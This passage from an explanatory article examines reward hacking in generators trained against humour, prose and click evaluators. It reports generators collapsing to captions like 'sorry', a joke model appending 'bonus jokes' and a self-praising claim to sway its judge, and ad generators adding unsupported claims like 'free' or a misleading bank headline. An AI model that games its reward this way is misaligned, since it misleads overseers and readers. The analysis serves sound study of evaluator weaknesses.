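error variance of the average = error variance of one × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

Averaging several evaluators helps less when they share errors. Suppose each evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If their errors are unrelated, averaging five evaluators raises the correlation to 0.79. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging five raises it only to 0.60, and adding more evaluators can't raise it above 0.63. Shared errors are likely, because developers tend to build all the evaluators from similar language models and train them on the same ratings. If the raters never saw a line with three exclamation marks, all five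 evaluators may overrate such lines.

Taking the lowest score is more cautious than taking the average. Suppose three evaluators give D scores of 1.9, 1.8 and −0.1, and give A 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. D has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.03, but A has the higher lowest score, 0.9 to −0.1. Each evaluator's scores include an arbitrary constant for each brief, so the developer must first subtract that evaluator's average for the brief. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one evaluator detects the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ensembles among several remedies that have had varying success. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others; according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

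Collecting new ratings deals with the unfamiliar texts themselves. Once training has filled the generator's output with lines like D, readers rate those lines, and the developer retrains the evaluator on the results. Lines that used to be unfamiliar are now in the training data. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance into k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new evaluator each time:

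extra gold gain = b × d × ln k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and new ratings do not reduce the shortfall caused by chance errors.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds, using general instructions and a gold evaluator with 7 billion weights in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

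Training each new evaluator on all the ratings so far worked far better than alternatives such as using only the latest batch or averaging the evaluators from different rounds. An evaluator trained only on the latest batch could stop penalising the faults in earlier lines, and the generator could start producing them again. Restarting the generator from its original version each round was also safer, because generators that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, restarting limits how far the generator can improve.

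The models were very small, with about 410 million weights in the generator and 70 to 160 million in the evaluators, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a current system. The simulated raters also answered instantly and for free. A bookshop that wanted four rounds would need to recruit four panels of readers and wait for each panel's ratings before continuing training.

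## Shortcuts that evaluators of humour and prose reward

Before paying for another round of ratings, a developer can check what the generator has started to write and which features of the text raise its score. Some may be *shortcuts*, which raise the score without making the text better. The exclamation marks in tagline D could be one.

### How emphasis could become a shortcut

Suppose the bookshop's evaluator learned from 1,000 pairs of taglines, in each of which only one line had an exclamation mark, and readers preferred that line in 700 pairs. Copywriters might use exclamation marks mostly for good news, such as a sale, so readers may have been responding to the news rather than the punctuation. But if the evaluator can't detect good news, the exclamation mark is the best clue it has, and the loss is lowest when the mark adds ln(700 ÷ 300), or about 0.85, to a line's score.

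D has two exclamation marks and no news. If each mark adds 0.85 to the score, D would score −0.2 without them instead of 1.5 and would rank last, as it did with readers.

The owner could test this by scoring "Books. Incredible, unforgettable books." A large drop in the score would show that the evaluator responds to punctuation, but readers might also like the calmer version less. To find out whether the punctuation is a shortcut, the owner would have to ask readers to compare the two versions. Published tests often leave out this comparison by readers.

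A test can only reveal a weakness that somebody thought to look for. Training can reveal others, because the generator tries thousands of texts and is reinforced for whatever scores well. But a weakness found by a test may never matter in training if the generator never writes text that exploits it.

### Laughter as a cue

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) looked for shortcuts in a reward for humour and then used the reward in training. The goal was a model that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation. Two language models share an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. One, the partner, sometimes jokes, complains or teases. The other, the generator, has to reply naturally in a sentence or two and isn't told to be funny. A third model, the audience, then continues the conversation as the partner, and the humour score depends on the probability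 that this continuation begins with laughter.

The audience model never learned from ratings, so the size of its errors is weak evidence about an evaluator that did. Such an evaluator can still be tested the same way, and it carries the same risk: if it is built from a language model, it also processes every "Haha!" and exclamation mark, and may learn to reward or penalise them.

Larson took 500 stored conversations and added "Haha!" to one of the generator's replies in each. This multiplied the audience model's predicted probability of laughter by about 580 (an average increase of 6.36 in its natural logarithm). A laughing emoji multiplied it by about 310. "Nice!" roughly tripled it, and "Okay." had almost no effect, so the model was responding to laughter in particular rather than to any extra word.

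Larson calculates the humour score by shifting the logarithm so that the lowest values count as zero, then dividing it by 18.4. A "Haha!" therefore adds about 0.35 points, while the target for the later training runs was a gain of 0.015. With no protection, a generator could have reached that target by adding "Haha!" to about one reply in 23.

The first countermeasure was to delete laughter from the generator's replies, but only in the copy that the audience model scored. The partner's laughter stayed in, and it also raised the score. Larson scored the same conversations with and without it and found that it added about 0.10 points on turns that followed a partner's laugh. Of the 19 features Larson measured in the training data, the partner's laughter best predicted which drafts in a group would score higher. The program could therefore encourage a dull reply because the partner had laughed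 earlier.

Taglines are less exposed to this problem because the candidates share a brief, so anything it adds to every score cancels out when they are compared. Larson's drafts came from conversations that had developed differently, so the effect of the partner's laughter on their scores did not cancel out.

Larson then used a list of cues to delete laughter from both speakers' text. Eight cues, including "lol", "Haha!" and two emoji, had each multiplied the probability of laughter by between 200 and 1,800, but they had no measurable effect after the change. Cues missing from the list still raised the probability. "(laughs)" multiplied it by about eight, and "xD" and three emoji multiplied it by between 80 and 270.

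The generator never exploited those gaps. In about 150,000 replies, the most common of the four missed cues appeared at most 15 times per 16,000, and the others hardly appeared at all. GRPO can only reinforce what the generator already writes, and 200 updates may have been too few to make such rare cues common, so a longer run could end differently.

Larson also points out that laughter in a reply might make it more amusing to people, which the tests didn't examine. If it does, deleting the laughter from the audience model's copy removes some real information along with the shortcut.

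### Shuffled words that pass for wit

Larson also tried a reward based on the idea that a joke should be surprising but understandable. A model predicts an ordinary reply, then one with a twist. The program converts both predictions and the actual reply to embeddings. A reply passes if it is far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist.

To test this, Larson shuffled the words of real text. Of 50 shuffled replies, 13 passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones. The embeddings probably captured which words were present far better than their order, so a shuffled reply could seem both unexpected and relevant. The test also did poorly at its main task, rejecting 38 of the 50 witty replies.

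The obvious fix is a fluency filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. On these examples, a fluency score separated the shuffled text from the real text perfectly. But when Larson combined the filter with the surprise test, the combination also rejected some witty replies. The combined reward failed other checks too, including one for agreement with a separate judge, and Larson didn't use it in training.

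Wit and nonsense both contain improbable words, so a filter strict enough to reject all the nonsense is likely to reject some of the wit. A bookshop could loosen the filter to reject only scrambled text, but it would then accept D, which is fluent.

### What three training runs changed

The reward Larson adopted combined the humour score with credit for staying on topic and for not repeating earlier replies, and penalties for certain formatting faults. The generator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights, and each run continued from the one before. For evaluation, Larson multiplied the parts together:

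combined score = share of replies on topic × (1 − worst repetition) × (1 + half the humour score) × format check

The format check is 1 if every reply passes and 0 otherwise, so a single failure brings the whole conversation's score down to zero.

| Run | Humour's weight in the training reward | Change in combined score | Change in humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | +0.059 | Almost none |
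| Second | 60% | +0.026 | +0.003 |
| Third | 60% | +0.090 | +0.009 |
| Third, retested on new conversations | 60% | +0.095 | +0.0148 |
| Third, retested again | 60% | +0.109 | +0.009 |

The third run was the first to use the reward with both speakers' laughter removed. It also used new practice conversations and four times as many adjustable weights, so the table can't show which change helped. Its humour score missed the target of +0.015 in all three tests, once by only 0.0002.

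Little of the gain in the combined score came from humour. The humour score rose by 0.009, which increases the product by less than half a percent and accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.090 gain. Most of the gain came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The generator was mainly making fewer disqualifying mistakes, but a developer who looked only at the combined score might have thought it had become much funnier.

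Larson doesn't rule out teaching humour with reinforcement learning, since the experiment tried only one kind of humour signal on one family of models. People didn't rate any of the trained model's conversations, so even the small gain in the humour score may not mean the model became funnier.

### A caption evaluator leaves its contest

Larson also tested Jestimator, an evaluator trained on ratings from the *New Yorker* caption contest. Given a caption and a description of its cartoon, it predicted the caption's percentile rank in its contest. It could also rank captions from contests that weren't in its training data.

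Larson then gave it replies from the office conversations, with the partner's messages in place of the cartoon description. It tended to rank them in the opposite order to the audience model, whether the partner had been teasing, joking or complaining. At least one of the two was therefore wrong, but this doesn't show which. Larson reviewed pairs on which the two disagreed and, in cases of clear preference, more often preferred the audience model's choice. This is weak evidence, because Larson was the only reviewer, had a stake in the project and was judging repetitive office talk. A choice of "no preference" also meant that neither reply was funny, and the test left those pairs out.

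Larson rejected Jestimator for training. That seems sensible even if we don't know which scorer was right, because there was no evidence that Jestimator could judge conversation. A small model trained to imitate the audience model's scores also failed. It predicted those scores poorly on new conversations and was itself sensitive to a laughter cue.

### What another caption evaluator learned

In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lange (2026) applied a caption evaluator only to the contest it was trained on. The evaluator was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and ranked about 65% of new caption pairs correctly.

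Lange looked at ten pairs on which the evaluator and the voters disagreed most strongly. In five of them, the evaluator scored a generic caption higher than one that depended on a detail of the drawing. One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. The voters preferred "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only if the hunters are skin parasites. The evaluator gave that caption a score of −0.86 and gave "I prefer it to the spray." a score of 0.93.

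The evaluator also gave low scores to captions with dialect spelling, deliberate typing errors or upside-down text. A caption with conventional punctuation and a familiar rhythm could therefore score well without being funny. Ten extreme cases can't show how common these errors are, and Lange considered three of the ten reasonable differences of taste.

In a larger test, Lange took 642 captions that included a tag beginning with "@", usually the name of the person who sent the caption in, and removed the tags. Scores rose by 0.38 on average, and 70.5% of the captions gained. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that adding a tag to one of two equally good captions would reduce the predicted share of readers who prefer it from 50% to about 41%.

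Lange treats this as an error, because a name has nothing to do with humour. But if voters saw the tags, they may have disliked them, in which case the evaluator predicted their ratings correctly. A generator could still earn a higher score by dropping tags, which is harmless but doesn't make its jokes funnier.

### From captions to "sorry"

These weaknesses became serious when Lange used the evaluator to train a caption generator, a small open model already trained on highly rated human captions. Some runs used only the evaluator's score as the reward. Others used a calculated reward that favoured surprising captions from which another model could still guess the cartoon. A third group combined the two.

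At a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, training had almost no effect, and about 70% of the captions were identical to those from before training. Removing the KL penalty or generating more drafts per group made no difference.

When Lange made the learning rate 100 times higher, the evaluator's average score for the run that used only that score as its reward rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the generator now wrote the same caption for all 44 test cartoons. Different runs settled on different captions, including blank space, "myth" repeated over and over, and a garbled sentence about a miracle. The runs with the calculated reward produced "sorry" repeated 44 times, which may mean a single "sorry" for each cartoon. The evaluator scored such captions higher than the 44 different ones the generator had written before.

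Here the shortcut emerged in training, without anyone designing an attack. The evaluator was trained on captions that people thought worth sending to a magazine, which didn't teach it that "sorry" is a bad caption.

Lange tried to teach the evaluator to score junk low by adding empty captions, repeated words and stray punctuation to its training data, all with a humour score of zero. The new evaluator had to score real captions above junk at least 80% of the time before it could be used with the generator again. It failed this test with two different proportions of junk, and "sorry" still scored higher than real captions. Its accuracy on human captions in that experiment also fell from 81% to 62%. Lange reports that the evaluator learned during training to tell real captions from manufactured ones 99.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its failure on the test.

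A few lines of code could have rejected a caption that repeats one word 44 times, just as a separate instruction check rejects a slogan that is too long. That would have removed this shortcut, but the garbled sentence about a miracle would have needed a different rule.

Lange had 46 people rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons: one from the contest's top 10%, one from the generator before reinforcement learning, and one from the generator after reinforcement learning at the low learning rate.

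| Caption source | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Top human captions | 66.4% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 18.9% |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 14.7% |

People preferred the earlier generator's caption to the later one's in 51.8% of direct comparisons, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. They preferred the human caption to the later generator's in 78.9%. The evaluator had predicted that the trained generator's captions would beat human ones in about 60% of comparisons. Those comparisons used a wider range of human captions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the evaluator overrated machine-written captions.

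### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

Shortcuts can also emerge when the scorer is a prompted judge. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post by agg on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment. The small open model Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO trained Qwen on the scores.

With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon repeated the same classic jokes. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 also scored originality. The average reward climbed steadily, but Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen also started adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

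Next, the experimenter asked the evaluator for a single humour score that took originality into account. The reward rose again, and the two best jokes got 9 out of 10. Several high-scoring jokes involved people cheated by the devil, so the experimenter restarted training from an earlier version of Qwen, but the eventual winning joke was still absurd.

No panel rated the jokes, so the evidence that they weren't funny is mainly the opinions of the experimenter and some commenters. The "bonus jokes" are a clearer sign of a shortcut. They appeared because GPT-4.1 gave them marks, and code could remove them by keeping only the first joke.

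The commenters tried to find a better judge, with mixed results. One asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 about the winning joke, and it gave the joke 6 out of 10. After the commenter explained that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude lowered the score to 3 and reasonably criticised the joke's parts as disconnected. Someone else tried Claude and got the same criticism, but a score of 7.

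One follow-up reversed the goal and rewarded the least funny joke. Another model produced a question about a coffee bean, a long string of gibberish, and then a paragraph claiming that people everywhere considered this one of the least funny jokes. The judge gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The gibberish alone may have been enough for that score, but the claim could also have influenced it. A bookshop should therefore give its evaluator only the tagline and the brief, without any remarks the generator adds about how good the line is.

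### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested what language models accept as good prose. AFP described his work in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star in March 2026. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly strange versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality.

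The models tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense above the plain version, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme examples included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also make a model judge the argument more or less favourably.

These are prompted judges, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator trained on readers' ratings would make the same mistake. The choice of question may also matter, because the plain version is deliberately dull and someone asked only about "literary quality" might take the strange one for experimental poetry. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are so different. People's ratings of the same sentences would help to settle this, but AFP's account includes none and describes the research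 as not yet peer-reviewed.

After similar tests in August 2025, Heilig suggested that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write prose that other language models rate highly. He inferred this from the model's behaviour, and it would explain the model's style and scores. But a model could also write and praise ornate prose because it learned both habits from the same text. Heilig later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. This is also an inference, and AFP's report has no response from OpenAI. If he is right, recognising the test phrases wouldn't protect the model against new ones, much as Larson's list of laughter cues missed "xD".

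Ornate words may not be the whole explanation. *What is Good?* (2026) made literary passages worse in controlled ways and had a language model score them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly, while damaging sentence structure lowered them most. The model may have recognised some famous passages despite the simpler words, which would have protected their scores. The result doesn't contradict Heilig's, because fancy words could add a lot to three flat sentences and much less to a passage whose sentences are already elaborate.

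### When readers like the style too

A shortcut is harder to tell from a real preference in the case of *kitsch*, art made for an easy emotional effect. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words and had GPT-4o write a new story from each one's premise. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from found GPT-4o's versions kitschy, even when they preferred them to the human ones.

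An evaluator trained on which story readers liked would learn to reward kitsch, and this would correctly reflect their preferences. Ten pairs is a small sample, but it illustrates why more ratings of the same kind can't always remove a style the client dislikes. If the client dislikes kitsch, someone has to ask readers about it.

A reward for style can also affect texts it was not meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced the habit partly to training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, during which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that this personality's instructions called for "playful use of language", and mentioning a goblin is an easy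 way to sound playful.

Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. If both shares cover the same responses, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A feedback loop in training had also spread the habit to modes that never received the faulty reward behind it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

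This shortcut was hard to notice because a single goblin in an answer is charming, so readers who rate answers one at a time might never object. Counting words across thousands of outputs reveals the pattern much sooner. A bookshop's developer could compare how often each word and punctuation mark appears in outputs from before and after training, then look closely at the ones whose use has grown fastest.

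### Length

Length is the easiest feature to count, and evaluators can learn to favour either long or short texts. Without a correction, Fein and colleagues' story evaluator favoured long texts. Captions in Lange's contest are normally short. Voters preferred a caption of roughly 145 characters about Andrew Lloyd Webber and a musical about cats, but the evaluator scored it well below "We have to stop meeting like this."

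Generators quickly learn to write longer text when length is rewarded. To check that the training program worked, Lange temporarily replaced the humour reward with a rule that gave one point to any caption that reached a minimum length. The length reward rose by 26% in 500 updates, under conditions in which the humour reward had barely changed. If an evaluator rewards both length and humour, a generator is therefore likely to write longer text before it writes funnier text.

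Growth in length can also go unnoticed. In another experiment, Lange ran repeated rounds of DPO on pairs ranked by the evaluator's score combined with the calculated reward. With a setting that makes improbable words more likely, captions grew to 2.5 times their earlier length, and the calculated reward rose sharply while the evaluator's humour score fell. The captions looked fine at the setting Lange normally used for testing.

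Longer texts may be padded, but sometimes a text needs the extra length to stay on topic. Either could explain why the replies in Larson's third run grew from about 113 to 122 characters. To find out which, a developer can ask readers to compare the new texts with shorter versions that have the same content.

If the extra length is padding, the developer can balance the evaluator's training pairs by length, as Fein and colleagues did, or subtract points for length when training the generator, as Meta did for its advertisements. Subtracting points also lowers the scores of texts that need the extra words. The bookshop's eight-word limit already rules out most padding, though a generator could still learn to use all eight words every time.

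## Field evidence from advertising copy

Most of the evidence so far comes from model judges or from people who knew they were judging. Online advertising offers a stronger test. A platform can randomly show people advertisements from one of two text generators while they browse, then count the clicks. The usual measure is the *click-through rate*, the number of clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement appears (its *impressions*). Millions of impressions can reveal differences far too small for a panel to detect. Higher scores from a generator's evaluator don't help it in this test unless readers also click more often.

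### Click predictors as rewards

In 2019, Hughes, Chang and Zhang trained a generator to write search advertisements from a product's web page, using a reward based on clicks. They did not test it on real users. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 15% of the generator's advertisements were nonsense, broken or otherwise bad. *Learning to Create Better Ads* (2020) used data from Yahoo's advertising platform to train a model that rewrites a weak advertisement, keeping some of its words and adding others associated with higher click-through rates.

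Wang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a click predictor on 207 million records of whether people clicked on human-written ads in Bing. Ads near the top of a page get more clicks regardless of their wording, so the predictor accounted for position and scored every generated text as if it were in first place.

The team expected trouble because the predictor had learned only from human-written text, so they rewarded the generator for matching the words of a human advertisement for the same product. They also penalised certain phrases, such as "lowest price", unless the product's page contained them. To find these phrases, they listed the common words that raised predicted clicks most and checked by hand which ones could be false.

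| How the generator was trained | Predicted click rate | Advertisements that broke a factual constraint |
|---|---|---|
| On human-written advertisements only | 0.290 | 7.4% |
| With the click reward but no phrase penalties | 0.357 | 84.0% |
| With the click reward and phrase penalties | 0.312 | 0.5% |

(The click rates are high because the predictor's training data contained an artificially large share of clicks.)

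Without the penalties, almost every advertisement contained words like "official" and "free". Adding the penalties removed about two-thirds of the predicted improvement, so most of that improvement had depended on unsupported claims. A fluency check wouldn't have caught this, because the version that broke the most constraints also had the best fluency score.

A list of phrases can't cover every misleading claim. One of the paper's examples of good output is an ad written for a search for Bank of America loans for vets. Its headline is "Bank of America Veterinary Loans", but it links to a company called 1st Med Financial. The paper presents the headline as attractive and relevant to the search, though a reader could easily take it for the bank's own ad.

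Bing already chose among several candidate advertisements by predicted clicks. In the field test, the team added the new generator's texts to the candidates for one group of users. Over 8.8 days, with more than 3.5 million impressions per group, clicks per results page rose by 1.31% and Bing's revenue by 1.68%. The generators in this test didn't have access to users' searches, so the test didn't include headlines like the one about the bank. The gains also reflect the combined effect of training and selection, since the new texts appeared only when they were selected for their predicted clicks.

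An evaluator trained on clicks can also be used only to select among lines. In *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), a study of email subject lines at the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, ChatGPT writes several lines for a post and the evaluator picks one. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a more cautious version, in which ChatGPT extracts the most appealing part of the post as the subject line, leaving less room for invented claims. Users get this line only if it passes the evaluator, and otherwise get the one a simple rule would have produced. A bookshop could likewise keep its current tagline unless a new one scored clearly higher.

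### Learning from clicks without an evaluator

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), a team at Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, used DPO to train their text generator directly, without an evaluator. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, they argue that clicks arrive too slowly and are too noisy to train a good evaluator. The generator wrote product titles, which were compared with the title a person had already written for each product.

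Early attempts to beat human-written product titles failed. With a language model's word choices made more random for variety, the share of its titles that beat the human one fell from 41% to 26% as the number of titles per product grew. A generator trained by DPO on 50,000 click-based pairs beat the human title for only 42.1% of products.

The team changed how they produced candidates by building a collection of successful titles, each with notes on how to imitate its structure. For a new product, the system found the five most relevant examples and had a model write one title in the style of each. This produced a million titles for 200,000 products. About half of the titles beat the human one, and that share stayed steady as the number of candidates grew.

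The new titles then competed with the human ones for two weeks on 5% of the sites' traffic. Each title that got a higher click-through rate became the winner of a training pair, with the human title as the loser. A second group of users saw exactly the same titles, which let the team check whether each win repeated. Each pair then received a weight:

weight = 2.5 × (lead over the human title ÷ largest lead for that product) × confidence

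Confidence is 1 if the new title won in both groups and 0.5 if it didn't. Suppose a human title has a click-through rate of 3.0% and two new titles have rates of 3.2% and 3.5%. If only the 3.5% title wins in both groups, its pair gets a weight of 2.5 and the other pair gets 0.5. The generator therefore learns mostly from titles that win by a large margin in both groups.

The team tested the result on a million other products, again for two weeks:

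| Method | Products where the new title won | Change in click-through rate against human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the most relevant example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on each product's best new title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Better candidates and ten times as many pairs probably mattered more than the weights, which are the paper's main focus. Ordinary DPO rose from 42.1% in the early attempt to 56.0% here, and the weights added another 4.2 points.

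The team discarded the cases where the human title won, so every training pair had a machine-written winner and a human-written loser. The generator could have learned to avoid common features of human titles, such as long strings of keywords, without learning much about which new titles work best. That may be good enough for a shop that wants more clicks.

After Alibaba began using the method on all its traffic in late 2024, click-through rate was 1.11% higher than with human titles, and revenue per thousand impressions was 1.02% higher. These gains are less than a quarter of the improvement in the test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a test result will carry over in full.

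### How Meta trained AdLlama

The largest published trial of an evaluator used as a reward for advertising copy comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. In the paper's example, a bookshop enters "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The tool offers several suggestions, which the shop can use, edit or ignore. The shop can run up to five versions, including its own, and Facebook's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

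The evaluator's training data came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several human-written versions of an advertisement's text. The versions had the same picture, headline and target audience, which let the team compare the texts alone. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. This produced about 7 million pairs, and the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair was marked as the winner.

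The comparisons weren't fully controlled. The older feature also tried to find the best version and show it more, and the paper doesn't report that each version reached a random sample of the audience. If the system showed one text mostly to people who were already likely to click, the evaluator could have learned to attribute their clicks to the text. As in the caption contest, a version that got few early clicks by chance may also have received fewer impressions, and the 2,000-impression minimum would remove some of those versions from the data.

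The team trained the evaluator with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. They also trained an evaluator to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The generator was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that Meta had already trained to imitate good rewrites, some written by contractors and some by a larger Llama model. The team then trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. Besides the usual KL penalty, they subtracted a fixed amount from the score for every token, because the generator tended to write longer and longer text. If the penalty were 0.01 per token, for example, a text with 30 extra tokens would need a score at least 0.3 higher to make up for its length.

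Even with both penalties, the generator over-optimised. Its score kept rising, but after a certain number of updates its text became irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore saved versions of the generator during training. To choose one, they scored the versions with a second evaluator, trained on a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts.

If the generator's score rises on the first evaluator but stalls on the second, the generator has probably begun to exploit chance patterns in the first evaluator's training data. Errors that both evaluators share could be caught only by the human comparison.

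### The ten-week trial

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 17,217 American advertisers to AdLlama and another 17,632 to the imitation model it was built from. Together, the advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. The main measure was each advertiser's click-through rate in Facebook's mobile feed, across all its advertisements created during the trial that sought an immediate response, such as a click, purchase or sign-up.

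| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted for advertisers' characteristics | About 3.1% | About 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.03) |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% (p = 0.005) |
| Text versions per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (p < 0.01) |

The p-value of 0.03 means that if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The published standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is good evidence that AdLlama helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

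The adjusted estimate controls for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, industry, budget and experience. The unadjusted estimate is about twice as large, but it pools all the impressions, so a few very large advertisers can change it a lot, even in a randomised trial. The team was right to lead with the adjusted estimate. Several other statistical models gave similar results, and a separate analysis found more clicks but no clear change in impressions.

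Advertisers with AdLlama created about as many advertisements as the others, but more versions of each. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions. It also makes the main result harder to interpret, because Facebook's delivery system had more versions to choose from. Suppose the click-through rates of an advertisement's versions typically vary by 10%, and Facebook always finds the best one. Going from three versions to four would then raise the expected rate by about 1.8%, and increasing the number of versions by 18.5% from three would raise it by about 1%. The extra versions probably explain some of the improvement, but not most of it.

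All advertisers in the trial had the tool, so the trial can't show that AdLlama writes better than people. It also can't show that reinforcement learning is the best way to use click data, because the imitation model wasn't trained on clicks. A fairer comparison would have used the imitation model with the same evaluator picking the best of several drafts, or a model trained to copy the winning text from each pair. In the Alibaba test, training on each product's best new title raised clicks, though less than DPO did.

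### How a weak evaluator could help

An evaluator with a measured accuracy of 57% may be better than that figure suggests, because luck affects which text gets more clicks. This may partly explain how such a seemingly weak evaluator could produce a 6.7% improvement. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2%. With 2,000 impressions each, they get about 60 and 64 clicks on average, but the worse text gets more clicks around 36% of the time. An evaluator that always picked the better text would have a measured accuracy of only 64%. One that was right three-quarters of the time would score 57%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the luck in the clicks.

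Many of Meta's texts had more than 2,000 impressions, which makes the labels on those pairs more reliable. The example therefore illustrates the possible effect of noise and doesn't estimate the evaluator's true accuracy. The Alibaba team found a related effect in training. Their DPO models picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs when trained on products with few page views, and in 57.6% when trained on products with many.

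Small advantages also add up. If an evaluator with 57% accuracy chooses between two texts for each of 1,000 advertisements, it picks the better one about 570 times. This advantage would not be noticeable in a single advertisement, but it would be on a platform with millions of impressions. Reinforcement learning can gain more than a single choice between two drafts because it accumulates such advantages over many briefs.

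The improvement also depended on stopping training in time. If Meta had kept training against the same evaluator, the generator would have scored higher but written worse text.

Finally, advertisers chose which suggestions to run. A shop owner can see at once that a suggestion is irrelevant or repeats itself, the same faults that appeared when training went too far. Facebook's delivery system then favoured the best performers among the texts the advertisers had accepted. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the evaluator, the advertisers' choices and the delivery system. A company that published a generator's top-scoring tagline without anyone reading it couldn't expect the same result.

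These explanations make some improvement plausible, but 6.7% is still large for this setup. Advertisers didn't have to accept suggestions, so the average includes text they wrote themselves. If half the impressions went to AdLlama's text, its advantage on those impressions would have to be about 13%. The paper doesn't report the actual share. The true effect may well be in the lower part of the range.

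### Clicks, sales and brand value

The Meta team acknowledges that clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which are what advertisers usually want. They used clicks because purchases are rare. If 3% of impressions lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, 2,000 impressions produce 60 clicks but only about one purchase, so differences in purchases between ads would be almost entirely due to luck.

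More clicks can mean fewer sales. Suppose the bookshop advertises online, and an honest line gets 300 clicks, of which 5% lead to a purchase. A line that promises free books gets 400 clicks, but only 3% lead to a purchase. The second line would score higher on clicks but sell 12 books instead of 15. If the platform charges by the click, the shop would also pay more for it.

The revenue gains at Bing and Alibaba don't settle this, because they measure revenue per thousand search pages or impressions rather than advertisers' profits. A platform that charges for clicks earns more when clicks rise, whether or not the visitors buy.

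A more recent system from the Chinese search company Baidu uses predicted conversions as its reward. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a generator with GRPO on 400,000 real search advertisements. They combined predicted conversions per impression with rewards for following the required format, for variety, and for being accurate, relevant and compliant with advertising rules. They added these rewards one at a time and compared the generators after 150 training steps:

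| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per impression | Variety | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The above, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| The above, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
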